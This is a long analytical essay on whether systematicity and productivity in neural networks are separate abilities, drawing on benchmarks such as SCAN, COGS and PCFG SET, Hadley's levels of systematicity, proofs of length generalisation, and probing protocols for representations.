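The Transformer leads on both the systematicity and productivity tests, and the other two networks are almost level on both. The networks rank in the same order on each test, so testing the two abilities separately did not reveal different strengths here. The order is also the same on the ordinary test set, so the Transformer may simply have learned the task better.

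The other three aspects provide better support for dividing compositionality up. The localism test compares a network's answer to a whole expression with its answer when it has to work through the parts one at a time. The convolutional network scored highest, at 0.59, against 0.54 for the Transformer and 0.46 for the recurrent network.

The systematicity test revealed a weakness that the ordinary test had hidden. Ordinary test items also require networks to recombine functions and strings, yet all three networks lost at least 20 points when Hupkes and colleagues withheld just four pairs of functions from training. They suggest that a network may learn a frequent pair such as "repeat copy" as a single operation, which doesn't help with unfamiliar pairs. The scores also varied by pair. The Transformer solved 80% of the items with "append remove_second" but only 53% of those with "swap repeat".

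Hupkes and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the three types of network, because they used settings from earlier work and did not search for better ones. The warning turned out to be justified, as most Transformer scores on these benchmarks in 2020 were much lower than they could have been.

### Different failures, different remedies

The best argument for separate tests is that they can show an engineer what to fix. A network that ends its output too early and a network that can't interpret "jump twice" may have the same average score, but they need different fixes.

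Stopping too early is a good example because a length test exposes it clearly. Kim and Linzen found that in 90% of the errors on COGS's nesting cases, the network had ended its output too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced their best network for SCAN's length split to continue to the correct length, its accuracy rose from 21% to 60%. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) traced the problem in Transformers mainly to how they track position. The original design marks each word by its position counted from the start of the sequence, and the network learns to stop at the positions where training sequences stopped. Relative positions instead mark how far apart two words are.

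Csordás and colleagues tested Transformers on a version of SCAN in which training commands need up to 26 actions instead of 22. Relative positional encoding raised accuracy on longer commands from 21% to 100% for a Transformer that uses the same weights in every layer. With the original limit of 22, 80% of the test commands also contain combinations missing from training, and the same network with this encoding reached only 20%.

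Failures on the held-out-word tests needed a different remedy. Kim and Linzen report that by 2020 a network designed by Gordon and colleagues had solved all of these tests. The network treats words of the same kind as interchangeable by design. Progress on the length split had been minimal.

Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* when they varied the position marking, size and weight sharing of small Transformers. Accuracy on SCAN's length split rose from zero to almost 20%, while accuracy on "jump" never exceeded 2%. Anyone who looked only at the average of the two would have learned much less about what the changes did.

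Ontañón and colleagues attribute the failure on "jump" to how rarely the network sees the word, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, "jump" made up about 10% of all training presentations and the networks still failed. Seeing the word in more combinations helped, so the remedy was more varied evidence about one word, which is a narrower matter than systematicity in general.

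Some hybrid systems with symbolic components had reached 100% on SCAN by 2020, but according to Csordás and colleagues, solutions inspired by SCAN brought only limited gains on other data sets. Length remains a problem for models without such components. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning did better, but accuracy declined with both methods once outputs exceeded 24 to 26 actions. The held-out-word split has become a routine check. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses it only to confirm the replication of an earlier model trained by meta-learning.

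### Two scores that rise together

On PCFG SET, the same changes raised both scores. Csordás and colleagues gained 15 points on each test just by training longer. Ontañón and colleagues got their best result with a larger network that shares weights across its layers. The third set of results in the table below comes from *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Ruiz, Ainslie and Ontañón, 2021). Ruiz and colleagues trained a Transformer to carry out one function at a time. Given the expression from the worked example, it would first write "append swap F G H , I J I J", then use that as its new input and do the swap. This is similar to a chain of thought, except that the researchers supplied every intermediate step during training.

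| Transformer | Productivity | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Hupkes and colleagues: original | 50% | 72% |
| Csordás and colleagues: longer training | 65% | 87% |
| Longer training, shared weights | 78% | 93% |
| Longer training, shared weights, relative positions | 85% | 96% |
| Ontañón and colleagues: best version | 63% | 83% |
| Ruiz and colleagues: basic version | 34% | 65% |
| Relative positions | 65% | 86% |
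| Step by step | 46% | 83% |
| Step by step, relative positions | 92% | 97% |
| Step by step, best version | 93% | 98% |

Ontañón and colleagues report both scores for 21 configurations in their main comparisons. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.98, so the second test adds very little to the first.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's shared cause would predict this correlation, but so would a general improvement in accuracy. Relative positions also raised the accuracy of Ruiz and colleagues' basic network on a random split, from 86% to 97%. A network that handles individual functions more reliably will do better on any test made of those functions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a single mechanism produces both abilities.

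The correlation would also hide a difference in the results of Ruiz and colleagues. Working step by step, without relative positions, removed about half of the basic network's errors on the systematicity test but only about a sixth of its errors on the productivity test. Relative positions alone removed more than half of the systematicity errors and nearly half of the productivity errors. An engineer who cared only about long expressions would have needed the productivity test to know that she should choose relative positions first.

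Even so, she could not have chosen the remedy from the score alone, because a remedy's effect depended on what the network already had, and neither test can show that in advance. Once the network had relative positions, working step by step removed more than three quarters of its remaining errors on long expressions. The benefit probably depended on relative positions because a step-by-step network still has to read the whole expression before it can carry out the first step, so it needs a way to handle unfamiliar lengths before the steps can help.

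### COGS case by case

Csordás and colleagues also raised the COGS total from 35% to 81%, mostly by not stopping training early. The total does not show which of the two abilities improved, because a model can score 81% without answering any of the structural cases correctly.

Ontañón and colleagues reported accuracy separately for each type of test. One version of their Transformer raised total accuracy from 28% to 48%. Accuracy rose from 31% to 90% on common nouns that move from subject to object, but fell from 60% to zero on verbs that move from the active to the passive. Accuracy on deeper nesting stayed at or near zero. The noun and verb tests both measure recombination, so a label such as "weak on systematicity" would have been misleading for a network that did well on one and failed the other.

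Much of the difficulty with nesting came from writing out the formula. When Ontañón and colleagues asked the network to tag each word with its role, so that a fixed procedure could assemble the formula, the best version scored 78% overall. On nesting deeper than any in training, it scored 68% for phrases like "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor" and 23% for clauses. It scored 30% on modified subjects. They conclude that the part of the network that reads the sentence may already have been able to analyse it. *ReCOGS* (2023) similarly argues that incidental details of the formulas the benchmark requires greatly affect performance. Raising low scores on the nesting cases therefore does not always require a network that understands deeper sentences.

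The structural cases nevertheless seemed for a time to require a different kind of system. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the lexical cases amount to filling fixed templates, while the structural ones need a parser that composes meanings by design. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) undermines the second claim. With more varied constructions in the training data, Transformers improved on structural generalisation in COGS from about 2% to above 90%. More varied training data had also solved the "jump" problem in SCAN, so the same kind of change has now worked for both a new word and new structures.

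Another recent result separates length from recombination. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system that, in a single training run, failed only one of the 21 cases in COGS. It scored 100% on all 18 lexical cases and passed both nesting cases, but scored 0% on modified subjects such as "the cake on the table". In the training data, modified phrases occur only to the right of the verb, and the system never learned to build one on the left. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, it is surprising that a system can handle deeper nesting and still fail such a simple recombination. But this is at most a minor problem for their account, because the system recombined words correctly in all 18 lexical cases and its one failure has a specific cause.

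## The case that productivity depends on systematicity

If a system could handle longer expressions only by recombining known parts, no unsystematic system could be productive, and every length test would partly test systematicity. Vegner and colleagues conjecture something close to this. They rank systems by how systematic they are and predict how productive each rank can be. They take the ranking from the computer scientist Robert Hadley, who proposed it in the early 1990s, after connectionists had presented several networks as counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

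### Hadley's three levels

*Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) grades a network by how much its test sentences differ from its training sentences. The table gives an example of each level. The sentences for the weak level come from Vegner and colleagues, and the other examples follow Hadley's.

| Level | Training includes | Test sentence | What is new |
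|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" | Only the combination |
| Quasi | "Bob knows that Jane saw Mary", "Mary saw Jane", "Jane saw Tom" | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" | "Tom" inside an embedded clause |
| Strong | "Look at the otter", "This is an otter" | "This otter is chasing the other one" | "Otter" as a subject |

A weakly systematic network was trained on every test word in the same grammatical position the word has in the test. A quasi-systematic network can also handle words inside an embedded clause, provided they appeared in the same position in a simple sentence during training. It would fail on "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" if "Tom" had never been the object of a simple sentence. A strongly systematic network can use a word in a position where the word never appeared in training, in simple or embedded sentences. In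 the otter example, a child at the zoo learns the word when her mother points at the animal, and soon uses it as a subject.

Hadley used the levels to show that connectionists had claimed too much. One network, by St. John and McClelland, learned to assign meanings to sentences built from ten nouns and ten verbs. It trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences and got 97% of the other 250 right. But each noun is the subject of 200 of the 2,000 sentences. If the split was random, training almost certainly included every noun as a subject, because all 200 of a noun's sentences are extremely unlikely to have landed among the 250 test sentences. The test therefore showed only weak systematicity.

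### The argument from new positions

Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity yields no productivity, quasi-systematicity yields productivity for some sentences, and strong systematicity yields all of it. The reason they give for the first part amounts to a short argument:

1. A system that is only weakly systematic handles a word only in positions where it has already met that word.
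2. A sentence longer than any in training puts at least one word in a new position.
3. Such a system therefore fails on every longer sentence.

Vegner and colleagues think that the systematicity test in PCFG SET, which withholds four pairs of functions, requires only weak systematicity, because training and test expressions have the same limits on length and depth. They think the productivity test requires at least quasi-systematicity. If they are right, the productivity test requires more systematicity than the systematicity test. That would explain why all three networks that Hupkes and colleagues tested scored lower on the productivity test, although longer expressions also give more opportunities for ordinary mistakes.

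The second premise is the doubtful one, because its truth depends on how one counts positions. Suppose a reasoner trains on chains of up to three premises, such as "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d", from which it must conclude that all a are d. The test adds a fourth premise, "all d are e".

| How one counts positions | In training | What the fourth premise adds |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the start | 1 to 12 | 13 to 16 |
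| Depth of the proof | Up to two steps | A third step |
| Role within a premise | Subject, predicate | Nothing |
| Relation to neighbouring premises | First term, link, last term | Nothing |

Counted from the start, "d" as the subject of the fourth premise is word 14, a place that no word filled in training. Depth gives the same verdict if the reasoner builds a nested proof, since joining four premises two at a time takes three steps. (The premises themselves form a flat list, so their own depth does not increase.)

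If a term's position is defined by its neighbours, extending a chain beyond two premises creates no new kind of position. A term can begin the chain, end it, or link two premises by being the predicate of one and the subject of the next. A two-premise chain already has all three positions, and each further premise only adds another link. Going from one premise to two does create a new position, because a single premise has no link.

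A simple procedure exploits this. The reasoner keeps a running conclusion, "all a are b", and when the next premise starts with "b", it replaces "b" with that premise's predicate. If it can treat a term as a link only when that term appeared as a link in training, it is only weakly systematic, but it can still work through four premises or forty. Forty premises need 41 terms, unless some recur. If the premises come in scrambled order, "neighbouring" has to mean "sharing a term", and the reasoner must search for the next premise, but the longer chain still adds no new position.

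Hadley's way of counting syntactic positions also goes against the second premise. He treats "Tom" as having the same position, object, in "Jane saw Tom" and "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom". On this count, another embedded clause adds subjects and objects but no new kind of position. Vegner and colleagues seem to count differently, since they appeal to length and depth when they classify PCFG SET.

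They could answer that novelty should be judged by how networks classify roles, and networks may well treat a familiar role in an unfamiliar position as new. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Its commands, based on SCAN, join two clauses, as in "run twice and jump". One of the eight verbs never fills one of the two clause slots in training but always fills it in the test. By Hadley's criterion, the test does not put the verb in a new role, because its role is the same in both slots.

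Wold and colleagues varied how evenly the eight verbs were spread over the other slot, measured as entropy. At zero bits that slot always contained the withheld verb, and at three bits it contained all eight verbs equally often. Recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers all did better as entropy rose, even though they had no built-in knowledge that verbs are interchangeable. Whether a slot is effectively new to a network therefore depends partly on how varied its training was. For a Transformer, it also depends on how the model marks positions. The second premise may be true of a particular network after particular training, but not of all systems.

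### From quasi to strong

What quasi-systematicity predicts about productivity depends on how Hadley's definition is read. It requires both the embedded clause and the sentence containing it to have the same structure as sentences in training. If this means the structure of the whole sentence, no test sentence is deeper than the training sentences, and quasi-systematicity does not guarantee any productivity. But structures could also be compared one level at a time. "Jane knows that Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" then consists of a familiar frame, "Jane knows that…", around a familiar kind of sentence, which can be analyzed the same way. On this reading, the system should handle sentences of any depth if their words appeared in the right roles in training, and fail on the rest, which is roughly what Vegner and colleagues predict.

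The prediction that strong systematicity yields full productivity is harder to defend. Hadley points out that a network can be strongly systematic without any training on embedded clauses. A network that could put any noun anywhere in a three-word sentence, but process nothing longer, would count as strongly systematic. He also treats depth of embedding as a separate matter. He regrets that the connectionist Jeffrey Elman did not say whether his test sentences were more deeply embedded than his training sentences, because generalising to greater depths is an important part of human thought.

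Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, quote a later version of the strong level that adds new embedded sentences but doesn't require greater depth either. Their own proposed hierarchy lists "novel positions" and "novel complexity" as separate levels.

Niklasson and van Gelder's experiment shows that a network can reach the strong level without any test of length. The network learned to rewrite "if p then q" as "not p, or q", and vice versa, with formulas that could contain one smaller formula. With four symbols there are 288 such inferences. Niklasson and van Gelder removed the 120 in which the symbol *s* appeared to the left of a connective and trained the network on the other 168. It then got all 288 right in each of five runs. A separate network had supplied a code for *s* that marked it as a proposition, so the trained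 network did not have to discover what kind of symbol *s* was. No test formula was more deeply nested than the training formulas, so the experiment did not test productivity.

One could make the prediction hold by counting every deeper slot as a new position. Strong systematicity would then cover all depths by the definition of "position", so the conjecture would be true but would not explain how one ability leads to the other.

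### Does productivity bring systematicity?

Baroni (2019) writes in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* that productivity "per se does not entail systematic compositionality". Systematic compositionality here means composition by rules that apply in the same way to everything of the right type.

Some of his examples come from outside neural networks. People generalise about concepts by judging how similar a new case is to familiar ones, which is probably too fuzzy to count as following systematic rules. The linguist Charles Hockett conjectured that at one stage of early language, speakers made new expressions by blending unanalysed wholes in inconsistent ways. Such a language would be productive without being systematically compositional.

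Baroni finds the same pattern in networks. In a communication game designed by Jacob Andreas, one network had to describe objects to another, and some of the less compositional codes it developed generalised to new objects just as well as the more compositional ones. On SCAN, recurrent networks better tuned than those in the original experiments scored 100% on the random split but 12.5% on "jump". They scored 2.5% on a split whose training data leaves out "around right" but gives plenty of evidence that "left" and "right" work alike.

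A convolutional network reached 69% and 57% on the same two recombination tests. Its errors did not follow any rule, so these scores do not show that it had learned some of the rules. It could carry out "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run", and "run around right" but not "walk around right".

These results are good evidence against the view that a network needs systematic rules to handle new expressions. They are weaker evidence about productivity in the narrower sense, because Baroni uses "productivity" to mean handling any new expression. The test commands in SCAN's random split are no longer than those in training, and Hockett's blends need not grow without limit.

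Another of his examples supports the narrower claim better, although he uses it to show how powerful rules are. Anyone who knows that "super-" attaches to adjectives can understand "super-good", "super-super-good" and so on without limit. A system that had learned only to stack this prefix on "good" would be productive but unable to attach "super-" to any other adjective, much like the line-climber in the toy language.

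### A proof that delivers both

*On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) shows mathematically when the two abilities occur together. The models it covers read a sequence of tokens, here vectors of numbers, and are trained on lengths up to some maximum T. Length generalisation means zero error at every length. Compositional generalisation, which is weak systematicity in Hadley's terms, means zero error at lengths up to T on every combination of tokens, provided each token occurred in training at the same position in the sequence.

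They illustrate this with multiplication of numbers between 0 and 1. Training pairs come from a diamond in the middle of the unit square, so the model sees 0.1 with 0.5 but never 0.1 with 0.1. Pairs from the corners of the square test whether the model generalizes to new combinations, and products of three or more numbers test whether it generalizes to longer problems.

The simplest theorem concerns deep sets, which are models that compute a contribution ψ(x) for each token x, add the contributions and pass the sum through an output layer. Suppose the true function has the same form, with contributions φ(x), and the model makes no errors on the training distribution. The proof has four steps.

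1. The output layers consist of weights, A for the model and B for the true function, followed by the same invertible function. That function cancels, which leaves A Σψ(x_j) = B Σφ(x_j), where the sums run over all tokens in the sequence.
2. Differentiating with respect to one token removes all the others. The two contributions of that token therefore have the same slope, so Aψ(x) = Bφ(x) + C for some constant C.
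3. Substituting this into the sums for a sequence of length T gives TC = 0, so C = 0.
4. Each token therefore contributes the right amount, whatever its neighbours are and however many there are. Every sum comes out right, for new combinations and for longer sequences alike.

Neither ability depends on the other in this proof. Both follow from the model's having learned the right contribution for each single token.

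Ahuja and Mansouri prove similar results for other types of model. All of these results assume unlimited training data and a model that can represent the true function exactly.

| Models | What training must also contain | Longer sequences | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sets of limited capacity | Every token value at each place | Proved | Proved |
| Transformers with one simplified attention block | Every pair of token values at each pair of places | Proved | Proved |
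| Small state-space and recurrent networks | Sufficiently varied tokens or sequences | Proved | Proved |
| Any finite set of models | Sufficiently long sequences | Proved | Not addressed |
| Larger models whose outputs vary smoothly with their weights | Sufficiently long sequences | Proved approximately | Not addressed |

In the first three rows, the same conditions produce both abilities. But the condition for Transformers is demanding, because training must cover every pair of tokens. Many recombination tests withhold some pairs, as when "jump" never occurs with "twice" in training. The theorem covers new combinations of three or more tokens whose pairs all appeared in training.

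The proof for finite sets of models shows why a model can generalize to longer sequences without generalizing to new combinations. If a model errs on the training distribution at some length, the error shows up once training sequences are that long. Because the set is finite, some finite length, possibly very large, is enough to rule out every such model. But a model that errs only on combinations the distribution never produces makes no errors on that distribution at any length, so longer training sequences cannot rule it out.

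Guaranteeing both productivity and systematicity requires limiting the capacity of the model class. Ahuja and Mansouri describe a model that matches the true function up to length T and adds a constant to the answer for longer sequences. Like the bounded combiner, this model is right on all new combinations within the training lengths and wrong on everything longer. They also describe a model that adds the constant on unseen combinations. If it does this only at length T, it still gets all longer sequences from the training distribution right. A class of models large enough to contain such functions guarantees neither ability, and having one does not guarantee the other. Ahuja and Mansouri show that perfect training scores don't rule out these functions, but not that ordinary training would find them.

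Their experiments agree with the theory. Small networks trained on sequences of up to ten tokens made very small errors on longer sequences and on unseen combinations. One of these networks was a Transformer with standard softmax attention, which the proofs do not cover. However, the labels came from a randomly chosen network of the same type as the one being trained. When the model could not represent the true function, length generalisation failed.

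Both abilities also follow if the model uses the distance between tokens, provided that tokens beyond some maximum distance don't affect each other. A longer input then adds no new kind of relation, just as a fourth premise adds no new kind of link to the chain of premises. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports a related pattern in networks that generate images of objects at given locations. The networks that can place more objects than they trained on tend to be those in which each part of the image depends only on nearby pixels and nearby locations.

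Other recent theory deals mainly with recombination. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves a necessary and sufficient condition for handling new combinations of known components, and checks the proof by computer. The model's computation must match the task's structure, and each component must encode what the training data require and nothing redundant. The result would presumably extend to longer inputs only if the model's computation grew with the task.

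*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) derives the behaviour of a model composed of several others. It states explicitly that the result carries over to a greater length if its assumptions hold there and each component model already works at that length. The theorem therefore assumes that the components are productive and shows only how they combine.

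### Which dependence claims survive

In the conceptual sense, neither ability entails the other. The reasoner that must have seen each term used as a link can still follow chains of any length, and in the models with an added constant, each ability occurs without the other. A weaker claim does hold. Both abilities, as Hupkes and colleagues say, rely on combining known constituents into larger wholes, so a productive system that uses constituents must be able to combine some of them. But such a system may only need to repeat one kind of combination, which is much less than systematicity requires.

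Vegner and colleagues' argument matters more in the operational sense. If a network treats later places in a sequence as new positions, a length test also tests whether it can use words in new positions, and a low score could reflect either difficulty. An experimenter using the chains of premises could ensure that every term had appeared in training as a first term, a link and a last term. Failure on longer chains would then be hard to attribute to unfamiliar local roles, although the later positions, counted from the start of the chain, would still be new.

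In the empirical sense, the proofs give a reason to expect the two abilities to occur together in small models with varied training data, and they offer one possible explanation for why the PCFG SET scores rose and fell together. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) provides limited evidence against this expectation. It defines compositional generalisation as correctly handling everything that can be built from the parts and rules in the training data, including longer stories and new combinations. Yet its quantum-circuit models and neural networks, tested on short stories about people and objects, scored within 5% of each other on productivity and at least 10% apart on systematicity. A single definition can therefore cover both abilities even though real models do not acquire them to the same degree.

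## The case that behaviour cannot settle either property

Nearly all the evidence about networks so far consists of test scores. Vegner and colleagues argue that high scores on recombination tests do not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose conclusion was about mental representations. The same objection applies to length tests. If we can learn so little from a score about what produces one ability, comparing two scores can't show whether the two abilities share a source.

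### Competence and performance

The argument relies on Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the knowledge or machinery behind an ability, and performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. A student can do well on an exam without competence by cheating, or do badly despite knowing the material because of panic. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which gives this example, says that psychologists watch for both possibilities in people, while researchers who study language models watch almost only for the first. *Representation in large language models* (2025) is more critical, saying that these researchers often take good benchmark scores as enough for competence and bad ones as a sign that it is missing.

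Vegner and colleagues treat representational systematicity as a competence that noise or limited computing power can keep from showing in behaviour. Some familiar causes of human performance failures, such as panic, don't apply to networks, so researchers have to decide which of a network's failures to count as failures of performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests locating a language model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and its performance in what it writes when prompted. The two can differ, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Probabilities therefore give researchers something better to measure, but they are still outputs, so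 measuring them doesn't settle whether the model's representations are systematic.

Research on animals shows how easily a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. In one task, an animal sees two red shapes and must choose which of two other pairs matches them, two blue shapes or one red and one blue. Psychologists took success as evidence that the animal grasped "same" and "different". Vegner and colleagues describe later work by Mike Young and others, who found that some animals respond only to how varied the items in a set are.

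### Three cases

Vegner and colleagues sort test results by whether the system behaves systematically and whether the task really demands it.

A system can succeed on a task that does not demand systematicity, and its success then does not show whether its representations are systematic. SCAN may be such a task, since Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks are enough for good scores. Another example is a Transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted each next turn extremely well, but it had learned impossible road connections, and far fewer of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to make a detour.

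If a task demands systematic behaviour and a system succeeds at it, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that the system has systematic representations. Their critics dispute this inference. A network that behaved systematically without such representations would refute it, but a researcher who trusted the inference would never notice that she had found one. Researchers on both sides therefore have to look inside the network.

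In the remaining case, a system fails a task that demands systematicity. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but a later stage may prevent it from using them. Vegner and colleagues cite a Transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained to recombine hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from its internal activity, but it failed on unfamiliar combinations. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the variables as an explicit input.

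Something similar may happen in language models. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested twelve open models on inferences such as whether a red car is a red vehicle (it is) and whether a small elephant is a small animal (it isn't). The models scored 33 to 43 out of 100 on this systematicity task, and always giving the same answer would score 33 on a balanced set. Yet simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' internal activity more often than chance. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the information is present but doesn't show that the models use it.

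### The same cases for productivity

Vegner and colleagues apply their cases only to systematicity, but the cases also apply to productivity, which is harder to test. A researcher can test every combination in a small enough language, such as all 14 short chains of "mother of" and "father of", but she can't test every length. A bounded combiner whose rule stopped at length one million would pass any length test that anyone is likely to run. The network is also finite and will only ever process a limited number of inputs, so any claim that its capacity is unbounded is a claim about its competence.

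A system can also succeed on long problems that do not require a long computation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies looped Transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly and so can spend more computation on longer problems. In one task, the network starts from a number and, at each step, multiplies by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed M. Suppose M is 30 and the last two multipliers are 6 and 5. A running total of *s* becomes 6*s* + 1 and then 5(6*s* + 1) + 1 = 30*s* + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever *s* was. The last two steps therefore determine the answer, even in a chain of twenty. If M is prime, earlier steps become irrelevant only when a multiplier is a multiple of M.

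One type of network handled chains longer than those it had trained on for all five composite values of M, but for only one of the three primes. When M was 50, the network answered long problems correctly, but Liang and colleagues could clearly recover the correct running totals only near the end of the chain, so there was no clear sign that it had worked through the earlier steps.

Failure on long problems can likewise hide an ability. The clearest example comes from the network in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). In each training episode, the network sees a few phrases from an invented language paired with sequences of colours, and must work out the sequences for new phrases. No training sequence has more than eight colours. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*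 reports a replication in which the network, when given the first eight colours of a longer answer, stopped with a probability of at least 0.98. Because the network has learned to stop there, its failure to give longer answers is little evidence of whether it could have continued correctly.

But the stop was only part of the problem. Even when the answers were short enough, accuracy on new phrases fell from 64.5% at eight words to 16.3% at nine and below 1% at ten. The network could reproduce at least 85% of the examples it had been shown at nine and ten words, so it was not simply unable to process phrases of that length.

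### BOUNDED-RS: rules for looking inside

Researchers often look for a representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from a network's internal activity. Vegner and colleagues emphasise a known weakness of probes, which is that they can recover information the network never uses, even when it is random noise in the data. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, therefore propose BOUNDED-RS, a protocol that requires several kinds of evidence and fixes in advance what a researcher may conclude from each pattern of evidence.

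1. The researcher writes matched sets of seven sentences. Two express the same meaning, for example that brisk Freya helps careful Kira, one in a simple active sentence and the other often in a harder construction. The other five change who acts, who is acted on, both people, which of them has which role, or which adjective goes with whom.
2. She states an explanation of the network's success, such as that it keeps track of who fills which role, and says what would count against it.
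3. She sets every threshold using control networks built to have a known status. In some of them, the role information is intact but the output stage has weakened access to it.
4. She checks that the network under study translates the sentences into correct logical formulas. This counts for at most 4% of the decision.
5. She tries to recover the role information from the network's internal activity, and compares the result with what word position and similar cues would allow.
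6. She intervenes while the network is writing its answer. She swaps the role information between matched sentences, removes it, or copies it from the easy sentence into the hard one. Each effect has to exceed that of sham interventions, such as copying information about the wrong role.
7. She discards effects that depend on unnatural internal states or that do not appear in the sentences where the explanation predicts them.

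The protocol converts each main measurement *x* into a score between 0 and 1 using sigmoid((*x* − τ)/*s*), where τ is the threshold and *s* sets how quickly the score rises. It reverses the sign where low values count as support. A measurement at its threshold scores 0.5. The combined scores lead to one of four verdicts. "Causal-use" means the evidence supports both the presence of the information and its use. "Present-only" means it supports only presence, and "Unsupported" means it supports neither well enough. The verdict is "Undetermined" if too much evidence is missing, if the checks fail or conflict, or if the best verdict leads the next by 0.10 or less.

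Cao and Wang work through one matched set, for which the verdict is "Causal-use".

| What the researcher measures | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of role information | 0.938 | Above 0.914 |
| Effect of swapping it, beyond the best sham | 0.512 − 0.181 = 0.331 | Above 0.245 |
| Effect of copying it, beyond the best sham | 0.464 − 0.161 = 0.303 | Above 0.245 |
| Effect of removing it | 0.276 | Above the control's 0.058 |
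| Share of interventions with natural internal states | 0.714 | Above 0.60 |
| Share of effects on the predicted sentences | 0.571 | Above 0.50 |
| Share of the required evidence available | 0.857 | Above 0.80 |

They applied the protocol to T5-small, a small pretrained language model, after training it further on 64 matched sets. They held out the other 32 sets, which included every passive sentence with a relative clause. The training sets contained passives and relative clauses only separately, yet the network translated all the held-out sentences correctly. The explanation that the network tracks who fills which role received the verdict "Causal-use" in all five training runs. A rival explanation, which appeals to geometric patterns spread across the network's activity, was judged "Unsupported". None of the 36 candidate patterns qualified, although 24 belonged to types that had already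 failed an initial screening. The negative verdict covers only those candidates and does not rule out other geometric explanations.

The strict rules seem to matter. Cao and Wang assembled 41 cases whose true status they knew. The network used the information in seven of them and did not use it in the other 34. Treating recoverable information as used would have given the wrong answer in 13 of the 34, and relying on interventions without the further checks would have given the wrong answer in seven. The full protocol was wrong about one. It recognised all seven genuine cases and withheld judgement on six of the 41. It was least reliable at distinguishing information that is merely present from information the network uses.

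This is good evidence that T5's correct answers depended on information about roles. It is weaker evidence about new combinations, because T5 had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which very probably included passives with relative clauses. It is not evidence about productivity, because Cao and Wang did not set out to test greater length or depth. A researcher could test productivity with matched sets of short and long chains, but a positive result would show only that the network uses the same information at each length tested.

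### The same standards for people and networks

The strongest objection to this case is that we judge people by their behaviour. We credit a listener with understanding "Mary loves John" without looking for constituents in her brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence that people are systematic and productive was how people speak, understand and reason. If that kind of evidence is enough for people, it should be enough for networks. Rejecting it for networks would also undermine the 1988 argument, which starts from the same kind of evidence.

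Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take roughly this position. They hold that networks show compositionality and productivity comparable to people's when both face the same empirical standards. Under compositionality, which for them covers systematicity, they cite the following evidence:

- Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination that they are unlikely to have met in training.
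- Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. In judging whether a generated image fits its description, people and models that handle both images and text do about equally well.
- Networks such as Lake and Baroni's can learn to recombine through practice, and they reproduce some of the ways in which people depart from strict rules.

They concede that a gap remains, because misspellings or a change of tone can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. But people are not perfectly systematic either, and both people and language models are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable.

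On productivity, Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared. The sentences were generally grammatical, so the novelty was not mainly due to error. Networks often fail on long inputs, but people fail on deep centre-embedding, and if limited memory excuses people, it may excuse some networks too. Better position marking and meta-learning also let some networks handle much longer inputs than they were trained on, which Griffiths and colleagues regard as an existence proof.

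The 67% figure does not help separate the two abilities, because a new structure need not be longer or deeper than the old ones. It is evidence of productivity only in the broad sense that includes recombination. The results on longer inputs concern productivity in the narrow sense, but Griffiths and colleagues limit their claim to "at least some situations".

Tim Woydt and colleagues read the evidence from meta-learning differently. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they retested Lake and Baroni's trained network on its 200 test episodes. In 179 of these, the combination of rules had already appeared in training, ignoring the particular words and colours. In the worst episode, the network got only 41% of the phrases right. It kept confusing two invented words, one meaning "twice" and the other "thrice", although its examples implied that they differed.

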